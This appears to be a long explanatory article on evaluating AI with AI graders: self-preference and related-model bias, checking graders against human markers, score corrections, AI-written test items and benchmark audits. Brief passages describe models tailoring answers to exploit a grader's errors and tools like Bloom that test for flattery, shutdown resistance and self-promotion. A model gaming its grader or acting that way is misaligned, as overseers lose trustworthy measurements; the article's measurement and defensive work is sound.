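On HealthBench, where the criteria leave more room for judgment, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. It was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy, and stronger for criteria that take points away.

One proposed explanation for why AI graders favour their own writing is familiarity. *Fairness or Fluency?* describes research suggesting that graders favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict. A model's own writing is usually easy for it to predict, so it could favour that writing without recognising it as its own.

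Not every study finds that AI graders favor their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), seven of ten models rated their own selections higher than those of others. No significant self-preference remained after the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two graders that barely distinguished good work from bad. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries. The bias therefore depends on the task and the model, so a designer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the marks.

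The simplest precaution is not to let a model mark its own work. This matters most in pairwise comparisons, where Pombal and colleagues found that models favored their own answers much more than when giving single scores or using rubrics. The bias matters less if the same model wrote all the answers, as in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, which compared search systems built around GPT-5.1 and used GPT-5.1 as the grader.

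### Favour towards related models

Using another model as the grader does not fully solve the problem, because that model may resemble the one it marks. Goel and colleagues measured resemblance by how often two models choose the same answer, including the same wrong answer, beyond what their accuracy would predict. They adjusted for accuracy because accurate models often agree even when they are unrelated. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

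The researchers compared nine graders with 39 models. Every grader gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, gave the 7B model from its own family 71% and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although the Llama model had scored 10 points higher on the multiple-choice version. A likely reason is that a grader without an answer key accepts wrong answers it would have given itself.

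Models can also become related through training. Developers often train a model on another model's writing, and it picks up some of that model's habits. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a small Mistral model on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini then compared the two copies' work.

Each grader tended to favour the copy it had taught. Suppose a copy wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher grades them and 40% when the other grader does. The teacher's figure is then 20% above the average of the two figures, which is 50%. In the experiment, this excess averaged 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the graders were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they came from a different series by the same company. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as teachers, there was almost no effect.

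The graders could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, so recognizing those answers does not explain why they favored them. Much of the effect came from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove differences in style, the excess in one test fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Changing the grader's prompt did not reduce its bias towards related models. The most effective remedy was calibration, in which the researchers estimated the bias from a separate set of examples and adjusted the verdicts to correct for it. On comparisons that people had also judged, this reduced the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points. A designer can also choose an unrelated grader, but it is hard to tell which graders are unrelated because few companies disclose which models wrote their training data.

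### Why a panel helps less than it should

Designers often use several graders and take the majority verdict. Suppose three graders are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time. If the graders always err on the same answers, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so paying for two extra graders doesn't improve accuracy.

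Real panels fall in between. If all three graders get the same 5% of answers wrong and their other errors are independent, the majority mark is wrong on about 5.8% of answers. Adding more graders could remove most of the extra 0.8 percentage points but none of the shared 5%.

Kohli measured how independent real graders are. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

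*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of graders and *r* the average correlation. For nine graders, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. However many graders join the panel, the result cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new ones make different mistakes.

The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent graders with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine graders agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with the 0.02% expected if they were independent. The best single grader did about as well as the panel on this test and better on two similar ones, but a designer would need the correct labels to identify it.

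Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences on which people disagree too. But Kohli found that the graders' errors were similarly correlated when they judged which of two replies was better, a task the panel got right 93% of the time. Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem, as the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the graders to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

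The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers.

Panels help reduce errors specific to one grader. In Pombal's study, a panel of five models from different families was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, because at most one of the five came from the same family as any given author. Disagreement within a panel also signals that a mark may be wrong. Kohli's panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous but only 63% when it was split, so split decisions are good candidates for human review.

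### Answers written to please the grader

Models can exploit any systematic error in the grader that marks them. If a developer uses an AI grader's marks as the reward in training, the training strengthens whatever raises the mark, including qualities that the grader overrates, even if nobody intends this. A model can also tailor its answers to the grader during a test if it knows or guesses how its work will be marked.

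The clearest sign that an AI grader's marks are going wrong is that they rise while results from programmatic checks or human markers stay the same. Other warning signs are marks that drop sharply under a different grader and high marks for answers that barely address the question. Designers can test for the latter by pairing answers with the wrong questions, as Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues did.

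Several precautions reduce the problem. Developers can use one grader in training and an unrelated one for the final test, and keep the test's rubric away from the model being tested. The grader should have to cite evidence for each mark, and it should treat everything in a submission as material to assess, never as instructions. People should also read some of the highest-scoring answers, since successful attempts to please the grader will be among them.

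## Checking an AI grader against people and correcting the score

A benchmark maker measures an AI grader's errors by having people grade a random sample of the answers the AI graded. The answers should come from the models being tested, because a grader's accuracy may vary with the kind of answer.

At least two people then mark every answer in the sample, using the same rubric and reference answer as the grader. They should not see the grader's marks, each other's marks or the name of the model. If they saw the grader's marks, they might adopt them, and the comparison would overstate how much people agree with the grader. They can discuss their differences and settle on one mark per answer, but only after someone has measured how often their original marks agreed.

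The standard for judging an AI grader is how closely people agree with each other, and that agreement can be surprisingly low. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 people marked the same 15 beginners' law exams in Germany. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average. An AI grader that differs from one of these markers by three points may be no worse than another person.

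### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items that two markers mark the same way. One example is *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can find and fix flaws in proposals for changes to large software projects, such as Linux. Its rubrics list the problems that the projects' experts raised and the changes they agreed on. Three models each mark every criterion three times, and the criterion's score is the median of the nine verdicts.

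To check these graders, two people independently marked 28 answers against a total of 852 criteria and agreed on 89.6% of the criteria. A single AI verdict matched a person's 89.9% of the time on average. The nine verdicts combined matched one person's on 92.4% of the criteria and the other's on 89.7%.

The difference between 89.6% and 89.9% is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. Marks on different criteria for the same answer are not independent, since a marker who misreads the answer may get several of them wrong. The researchers therefore resampled whole answers to estimate the uncertainty, which gave a range of 87.4–91.9% for the agreement between the two people.

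Percentage agreement can also be high by chance. One person decided that the answers met 27.7% of the criteria, and the other 32.3%. If both had marked at random with these frequencies, they would still have agreed about 58% of the time, mostly by both saying no. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

κ = (0.896 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.75.

When a single AI verdict was compared with a person's, kappa was 0.74. By either measure, the AI graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

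But neither measure shows whether the AI graders were too strict or too lenient. Their combined verdict gave credit for 22.4% of the criteria. It differed from the first person's verdict 65 times, and in 55 of these cases the AI graders withheld credit that the person had given. They did the same in 86 of the 88 disagreements with the second person. Their total was therefore 5 points below the first person's and 10 points below the second's.

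This strictness shows in the combined verdict's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). With the first person's marks taken as correct, sensitivity was 77% and specificity was 98%. With the second person's marks taken as correct, they were 69% and more than 99%.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends evaluating a grader by its balanced accuracy, the average of its sensitivity and specificity. A grader that rejected everything would agree with the first person on 72% of the criteria, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, the same as guessing.

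### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures has a natural pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the grader represents a group of human markers at least as well as one of those markers does.

Suppose three people give an answer 12, 10 and 11 points, and the AI grader gives it 10.5. The test sets aside the person who gave 12. The grader's score is half a point from each of the remaining marks, while that person's score is two points from the 10 and one point from the 11, so the grader represents the rest of the group better on this answer.

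The test repeats this for every answer and every person. For each person, it calculates the share of answers on which the grader was at least as close to the others as that person was, and the share on which the person was at least as close as the grader. The grader beats the person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the greater cost of human marking. The test corrects for the number of comparisons, and the grader passes if it beats at least half of the people.

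Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three markers and 50–100 answers. With an allowance of 15 percentage points, a grader that is at least as close on 48% of the answers can beat a person who is at least as close on 55%, provided the sample is large enough. A grader that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but not necessarily as good as a person.

The test was designed for cases where the same people mark every answer, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws several human marks for each answer, replaces one with the AI grader's mark, and measures how much agreement among the marks changes. By default, it accepts an increase in disagreement of up to 10%. If agreement between people is 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.4 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement with the AI grader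 included must be reliably above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 collections of human judgments. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and collection, or 95 with the best of five prompting methods. Often, about 100 items were enough. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a designer can't assume a grader that passed on someone else's benchmark will pass on a new one.

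A grader does better on both tests if it makes the same mistakes as the human markers. Omar and colleagues warn that a grader can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of the markers.

### A grader that passed on human work and failed on AI work

Nagl and colleagues applied Calderon's test to an AI grader of German legal reasoning. The task was to write a full solution to an exam case. The grader, GPT-5.4-mini, marked each solution out of 100 using a reference solution and a ten-part rubric.

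For each of 15 cases, the researchers selected one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person who could use AI, and one by a model. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution without knowing who or what had written it. The researchers counted the first two kinds as human-written, so half of the "human" solutions may contain AI text.

| GPT-5.4-mini compared with the reviewers | 30 human-written solutions | 15 AI-written solutions |
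|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the reviewers' average mark | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average distance from the reviewers' average, in points | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Share of reviewers beaten in Calderon's test | 60% | 0% |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Five other models graded the solutions. Of these, only Claude Opus 4.7 also passed on human-written work, and none of the six passed on AI-written work.

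Part of the failure may come from the small sample. Each reviewer had marked 14–21 of the human-written solutions but only 7–11 of the AI-written ones, far fewer than Calderon and colleagues recommend. On human-written work, Opus 4.7 beat one reviewer by being closer to the other reviewers on 58% of 19 solutions. On AI-written work, GPT-5.4-mini was closer than the same reviewer on 56% of nine solutions, but this was not enough for a significant result. The passes are also uncertain, because no grader was reliably above the pass mark on either kind of work when the researchers resampled the solutions.

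On average, GPT-5.4-mini was at least as close as a reviewer on 62% of the human-written solutions and 41% of the AI-written ones. The small sample doesn't fully explain this gap, because a smaller sample makes an average less certain but doesn't push it down. The reviewers were also about as consistent on AI-written solutions as on unaided human ones. The reliability of their average mark, where 1 is perfect, was 0.87 and 0.88 respectively, and 0.71 for solutions written with AI help.

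Results for some of the other graders are stronger evidence that a check on human work may not apply to AI work. Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks were 6.8 points above the reviewers' average on human-written solutions and 18.2 points above it on AI-written ones. If a designer had subtracted 6.8 points from every model's score based on the check on human work, the scores would still have been about 11 points too high. That difference is roughly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

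GPT-5.4-mini's average mark, by contrast, was within half a point of the reviewers' average on both kinds of work. Only 15 of the solutions were AI-written, though, so the true difference for those could be as large as nine points. Its errors on individual solutions were large but went in both directions, so they mostly cancelled out. In *SLR-Eval*, the AI graders agreed well with people on individual criteria, but most of their errors went in the same direction.

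A benchmark score is an average over many answers, so the grader doesn't have to be close on every answer, as it would if it were giving a student a single mark. Errors that cancel out do less harm to the average than smaller errors that all raise or all lower it, and a designer can measure and correct these one-sided errors.

### Correcting a yes-or-no score

For a grader that only accepts or rejects answers, the correction follows from its sensitivity and specificity. Let *t* be the true share of correct answers. The grader accepts some of the correct answers, and it also accepts some of the wrong ones by mistake:

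reported rate = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *t* gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed for an example. Its benchmark includes 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency about fire-safety rules. GPT-4o judged whether a model's answer was correct and complete enough, using the agency's official reply as the reference. Two of the researchers checked the grader by independently marking answers that GPT-4o had itself written, and their kappa was 0.88.

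| Grader's verdict | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The sensitivity is 61.2 / 72.0, or 0.85, and the specificity is 27.1 / 28.0, or 0.968. The corrected rate is therefore

(0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.589 / 0.818 = 72.0%.

The grader was too strict, even though the same model had written the answers. Chae and colleagues found that it often rejected answers that were more specific than a brief official answer, as well as correct answers that lacked detail.

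The corrected figure matches the human one exactly because both come from the same table, so this example shows the arithmetic but does not test the method. The formula is useful for answers that only the grader has marked. In the main experiment, GPT-4o's reported score was 59.0% when it received all the relevant legal documents and 44.0% when it had to rely on a search system. If the same error rates apply, the corrected scores are 68.2% and 49.9%. The gap grows from 15 points to about 18 because a grader's errors make the measured difference smaller than the real one.

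The correction has its own uncertainty. Suppose people mark 200 answers to estimate the error rates in the table, and the grader then marks another 5,000. The 95% margin of error for the corrected score would be 1.6 points if the designer treated those error rates as exact, but it is 5.6 points when their uncertainty is included. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to calculate an interval that accounts for the uncertainty from both sets of answers.

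A poor grader makes the correction unstable. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is only 0.1, so a chance error of 2 percentage points in the reported rate becomes 20 points in the corrected one. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the grader accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate from its marks.

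### When the correction leaves models in the wrong order

The formula also assumes that the error rates apply to the model being scored. Suppose model A answers 80% of the questions correctly and model B 78%. The grader accepts 85% of A's correct answers but 95% of B's, perhaps because B's style is closer to its own. With a specificity of 0.968 for both, the reported scores are:

- A: 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.032 = 68.6%
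- B: 0.78 × 0.95 + 0.22 × 0.032 = 74.8%

A, the better model, is now about 6 points behind B. Correcting both scores with the average sensitivity of 0.90 gives 75.4% for A and 82.5% for B, which widens the gap to about 7 points. Applying the same correction to every model can't fix the order, because a higher reported score gives a higher corrected score. Only separate corrections, based on human marks for each model, recover 80% for A and 78% for B.

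*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using the same grader error rates for different models by default. Researchers who do so should justify it and report how much the grader's quality differs between the models. The paper also warns that even a small remaining bias can reverse the ranking of two models with nearly equal scores.

In *BenGER*, Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.4 by 2.7 points when GPT-5.4-mini was the grader, but lost by 0.9 points when Gemini 3.1 Pro was. The overall ranking of the 12 systems changed much less, and every other grader's ranking had a correlation of at least 0.92 with GPT-5.4-mini's. An uncorrected grader may be good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to decide which of two similar models is better.

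A grader's error rate can also vary within one model's answers. The grader may accept nearly all correct answers to easy questions but reject many correct answers to hard ones. If the human-graded sample has a larger share of easy questions than the full test, the correction will be wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of its method that lets the grader's accuracy differ between groups of answers.

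### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't require estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Science* in 2023. The designer has the grader mark every answer, then uses human marks on a random sample to estimate how far the grader's average is off.

With error rates like those in Chae's table, it could work as follows:

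1. The grader marks 5,000 answers from one model and accepts 62.1% of them.
2. People mark a random sample of 200 of these answers.
3. Within the sample, the designer subtracts the grader's average mark from the people's. With these error rates, the expected difference is 10.8 − 0.9 = 9.9 points.
4. The designer adds this difference to the grader's average for all 5,000 answers, which gives 72.0%.
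5. The margin of error combines the uncertainty in the 5,000 AI marks with the uncertainty in the difference.

The method works with points as well as yes-or-no marks, however lopsided or uneven the grader's errors are. The sample has to be random and come from the same answers. If people mark only the answers that look suspicious, the difference will be wrong unless the designer adjusts for how they chose them. Comparing several models requires a sample from each.

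Prediction-powered inference gives a 95% margin of about 4.7 points in this example. With the 200 human marks alone, the margin would be 6.2 points, and people would have to mark about 346 answers to bring it down to 4.7. The earlier formula gives a wider margin of 5.6 points because it uses the human sample only to find the error rates and ignores the share of correct answers in it.

PPI++, a later version by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, adjusts how much weight the AI marks receive. This reduces the margin to about 4.2 points here. If the AI marks are useless, their weight falls towards zero and the result is close to the human average. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the approach to systems that rank items.

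Small differences still take a lot of human marking to measure. For models A and B above, people would have to mark about 3,200 answers from each to reduce the margin for the difference to 2 points. With unlimited AI marks and the basic method, they would still have to mark about 1,500 from each.

### How much human marking a grader can save

The more closely the grader's marks follow people's, the fewer human marks are needed. If AI marks are free and unlimited, the number of human marks needed for a given precision is multiplied by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of marks. In Chae's table, *r*² is 0.57, so 43 human marks combined with the grader give about the same precision as 100 human marks alone.

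Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it marks, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of human marks needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

Yes-or-no marks give the simplest example of this limit. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly and the grader gives the right verdict on 90% of its answers. The most useful grader with that accuracy errs only by rejecting correct answers. Its *r*² is 0.44, so people still have to mark 56 answers for every 100 they would mark without it. A grader that accepts everything also gives the right verdict on 90% of the answers, but it saves people no marking. If the grader is no more accurate than the model, its best possible *r*² approaches one half as the model's accuracy approaches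 100%.

Chae's grader saved more than half of the human work. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the grader was more accurate than the model it graded. It gave the right verdict on 88.3% of the answers, while the model answered 72.0% correctly. GPT-4o was both the grader and the model, but as the grader it was also given the official reply. A good reference answer or rubric can therefore save human work in two ways, by making the grader more accurate and by allowing savings beyond the theorem's limit. The limit matters most when a new model answers questions without reference answers and the only available graders are weaker than the model.

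The result assumes that the human marks are correct, so it doesn't count the extra work needed when experts disagree. It also assumes that people mark a random sample of the answers the grader marks, that the grader's verdicts are better than chance, and that the designer knows nothing in advance about the grader's errors. If the designer had good reason to believe that the grader makes the same errors on two models, human marks for one could help correct the other's score, and the saving could be larger. The example of models A and B shows what can happen when that belief is wrong.

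## Letting AI write and check the exam

People wrote most of the tests described so far, including ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's Last Exam. AI can now do part of this work by writing new items, varying existing ones, or looking for errors in items and answer keys. Looking for errors carries the least risk because a person can check each suspected error before changing anything, whereas a fault in a new item distorts the scores until somebody notices it.

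### How a model can write an item it could not solve

If a model invents a question and then works out the answer, the answer key is only as reliable as the model's ability to solve it. A designer can avoid this limit by having the model start from the answer. To write the earlier factoring problem, an author only multiplies 83 by 97, while the solver has to search for the factors of 8,051. Similarly, a model can write a working function, run it on chosen inputs, record the outputs as the key, and then describe the task.

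A program can also produce questions and their answer keys together. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark about behaviour and body movement in first-person video, works largely this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash fills in fixed question templates, and predefined rules derive the correct answer and the wrong options from existing annotations. Four models then try each question without the video. If Gemini and at least one other model answer correctly, the designers remove the question because a solver can probably guess the answer from the wording.

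A small colour puzzle shows how a hidden rule becomes a finished test item. The rule is to paint every block in the colour of the longest block. A program generates random rows of coloured cells, applies the rule to each and prints the results as examples. In the table, R, B, G and Y are colours and a dash is an empty cell.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R R – B B B – G | B B – B B B – B |
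| Example 2 | G – R R | R – R R |
| Test | Y Y Y – B B – R | ? |

The program stores the key, Y Y Y – Y Y – Y, which it produced just by applying the rule that the solver has to discover.

Suppose ten people try the puzzle, and six paint everything yellow while four paint everything blue. The four think the second block sets the colour, which fits both examples. The answer key is correct for the author's rule, but the examples don't single out that rule. The designer can add a third example, in which G G – B – R becomes G G – G – G, and test the puzzle on new people. A program could also search for competing rules, but only among those someone thought to include.

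### Varying and converting existing items

Varying an existing item is easier than writing a new one. A designer can turn a word problem into a template, have a program choose new numbers, and recalculate the answer. If a model solves the original but fails many of the variants, it may have memorised the original.

Even simple templates can produce questions that make no sense. If a program freely chooses both numbers in "Ana has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many are left?", it may write a version in which Ana has 5 apples and gives away 12. The recalculated key is then −7, which is correct arithmetic but not a possible number of apples.

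Converting an exam for people into a benchmark can introduce other errors. In early runs of *JFinBench*'s automatic conversion, the software sometimes treated a list of conditions in a question as the answer options. It also left "continued on the next page" in questions that crossed a page break. Human reviewers caught these errors, which is one reason the final step still includes human review.

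### Behavioural tests written and scored by AI

AI can also write tests of how a model behaves, such as whether it flatters users or resists being shut down. Instead of an answer key, these tests need a judgement of whether the behaviour occurred. Anthropic has released two tools that automate both the scenarios and the scoring. Petri uses long conversations with simulated users and tools to find problems that researchers had not anticipated. Bloom measures how often a model shows a behaviour the researcher has chosen.

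*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tests for a behaviour in four stages. A model first studies a description of the behaviour, then invents scenarios that might provoke it. In the third stage, a model plays the user and simulates the results of any tools. Finally, an AI grader scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. One of the behaviours tested is encouraging a user's delusions, such as his belief that he can talk to his pet by telepathy.

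To check the grader, the researchers scored 40 conversations by hand. The rank correlation with their scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two best of 11 graders. With only 40 conversations, the true figure for Opus could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 0.9. The comparison may also favour Opus and Sonnet, because the researchers had refined the grading instructions by studying those two models' mistakes. A grader can have a high rank correlation and still give scores that are too high overall, which matters when the result depends on a threshold of 7. Opus agreed with people most consistently at the two ends of the scale. These figures apply to Bloom, so Petri's scores need to be checked separately.

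In another test, the researchers instructed copies of a model to behave in ten unusual ways and compared each copy with the ordinary model. Bloom told the copy apart from the ordinary model in nine of the ten cases. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read those conversations and found that the ordinary model already promoted itself about as often as the copy did.

Bloom's results also depend on which model runs the conversations. One of the ten behaviours was becoming more cheerful as a conversation went on. The instructed copy scored about 6 points above the ordinary model on this behaviour when other models played the user, but only about 1 point above it when GPT-5 did. A low rate may therefore mean that the scenarios failed to provoke the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting the configuration with every result. They also advise against using Bloom to check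 whether a proof is correct or a program works, because the grader may not be able to tell.

### How AI-written items go wrong

Errors in an answer key are especially harmful when the model that wrote the key also takes the test. Suppose a model answers 80% of its own questions correctly and uses its answers as the key. If it gives the same answers on the test, it scores 100%. A better model that answers 90% correctly scores only about 72% if its errors are unrelated to the first model's, because it matches the key only where both models are right.

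*Silencer* (2025) divides a benchmark's bias towards the model that wrote it into the effects of the questions' style, their subject matter and the answer key. To isolate the effect of the key, the researchers combined questions written by people with answers from a model. All three effects raised that model's score, and the key contributed most. Building a question backwards from a known answer removes the bias from the key, but not the bias from style or subject matter.

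Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured the bias in tests without an answer key. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, for which there is little training data. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each test graded the translations. Each model ranked itself first. Claude's average rank (1 is best) was 1.12 on its own test and 1.67 on the other two.

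The researchers then replaced the AI graders with an independent program for scoring translations. The models still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 positions higher on texts they had written themselves, compared with 0.26 to 0.55 when they also did the grading. Part of this advantage came from writing easier texts. When Gemini had to supply an English translation with each Bemba text, it wrote texts it could translate much better, and its error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7.

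The bias was much smaller when the models wrote the source texts in English. In a separate test with open-ended English prompts, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 positions higher, roughly the same as in Bemba. Having a model write in a language it handles well therefore helps, but it may not remove the bias.

*AutoCodeBench* (2025), an automatically built programming benchmark, used only DeepSeek models to write its problems so that any bias would be confined to one known model family. In a sample of 3,600 problems, having one DeepSeek model criticise the problems helped OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped the DeepSeek model that had generated the code. The paper concludes that the bias was minimal, but warns that such bias is becoming harder to measure because developers increasingly train models on the output of other companies'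 models.

AI-written items may also be too similar. In Xu's study, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed and the prompt asked for variety. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba were heavily repetitive, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. The study also compared each model's 50 most varied texts with its 50 most similar. With the varied texts, Claude's advantage from having written the test disappeared, but Gemini's fell only from 0.24 to 0.17 positions.

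Similar items also make a benchmark less precise than its size suggests. At one of Bloom's settings, a set of 50 conversations contains only ten distinct scenarios, each in five versions. If results for versions of the same scenario correlate at 0.5, the formula used earlier for panels of graders gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent items per scenario. The 50 conversations then give about as much precision as 17 independent ones.

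Ambiguous items are harder to recognise because they can look like difficult ones. One sign is that capable solvers settle on two different answers, as in the colour puzzle. Another is that experts disagree with the answer key. In Phan and colleagues' own audit of Humanity's Last Exam, the disagreement rate was 15.4%. For biology, chemistry and health, it was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement.

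Some items have no solution. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) describes a chemistry question from Humanity's Last Exam that gave the wrong molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy its conditions. Every model fails such an item, but every model may also fail a solvable item that is hard. A person can show that an item is solvable by solving it.

Keeping only questions that models fail makes all these faults more common. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter leaves 190 sound questions. If the models never match a wrong key, all 50 faulty questions also remain, and their share rises from 5% to 21%. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam was about as strict.

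The organisers also offered prizes for the best questions. The top 50 earned $5,000 each and the next 500 $500 each, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*. The prizes attracted experts, but a contributor could get a question past the models with a wrong answer key as well as with a difficult problem.

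### What audits have found

The best evidence about faulty items comes from benchmarks that people wrote or assembled from human work. Zhai and colleagues reviewed all of Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse's earlier review covered only the biology and chemistry questions.

OpenAI audited two programming benchmarks that use real changes to software projects. In both, the model receives the existing code and a description of the change, and hidden tests check its solution. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the older benchmark, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as its replacement. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) includes a smaller check of statistics exams written for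 people.

| Benchmark | Items reviewed | Who or what found the faults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | Not given | People and AI together | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| Humanity's Last Exam | All 2,500 | Experts, helped by models | 668 sound, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | At least six engineers per task | 59.4% faulty (82 tasks) |
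| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731, chosen by an automatic filter | AI agents, with a researcher's final judgment | 200 broken |
| SWE-Bench Pro | The same 286 | Five engineers per task | 249 broken |
| High-school statistics exam | 25 multiple-choice questions | Models flagged questions, people checked them | 2 wrong keys |

Experts revised 1,143 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but not all of these had wrong answer keys. Sometimes the experts corrected only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores. The models' scores give a better estimate of how many questions had their wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points on the text-only questions with such changes and by 10 points on the whole text-only exam. Since only those questions could have moved the overall score, they must make up about 26% of the text-only exam. Most of the other models' results imply nearly the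 same share.

After the corrections, all seven models in the published results scored higher on the revised questions than on the exam as a whole. One possible explanation is that the models could have answered many of these questions from the start, and the questions passed the filter only because their key or wording was faulty. But the experts also saw answers and repairs suggested by models, so some corrections may have moved the key towards the answers models tend to produce.

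One corrected question concerns a method in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. Test-takers had to say what share of the draft should be accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 100%, because different hardware operations produce slightly different numbers. The experts changed it to exactly 100%, because the question was about the algorithm and the two sets of probabilities are identical in theory.

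Checking the items once was not enough for SWE-bench Verified. Before its release in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. The later audit covered only the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task's tests required a function name, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For one of these tasks, the tests covered three bugs but the description mentioned only one.

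On SWE-Bench Pro, the AI agents could run the tests and inspect the surrounding code. The agents and the researcher were more conservative than the engineers, particularly about tests that accept incomplete solutions. Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it.

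*Beyond Accuracy* used a simpler check. The researchers went back to the original exam whenever at most one model had matched the key. This takes little work, but it can't catch a wrong answer in the key that several models also gave.

### How faulty items limit scores

If 82 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks reject every reasonable solution, a flawless programmer can pass only 418, or 83.6%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so that model had only 2.7 points left to gain, not 19. The limit also makes models harder to compare. Two models that solve 90% and 95% of the sound tasks would score 75.2% and 79.4%, a gap of 4.2 points instead of 5.

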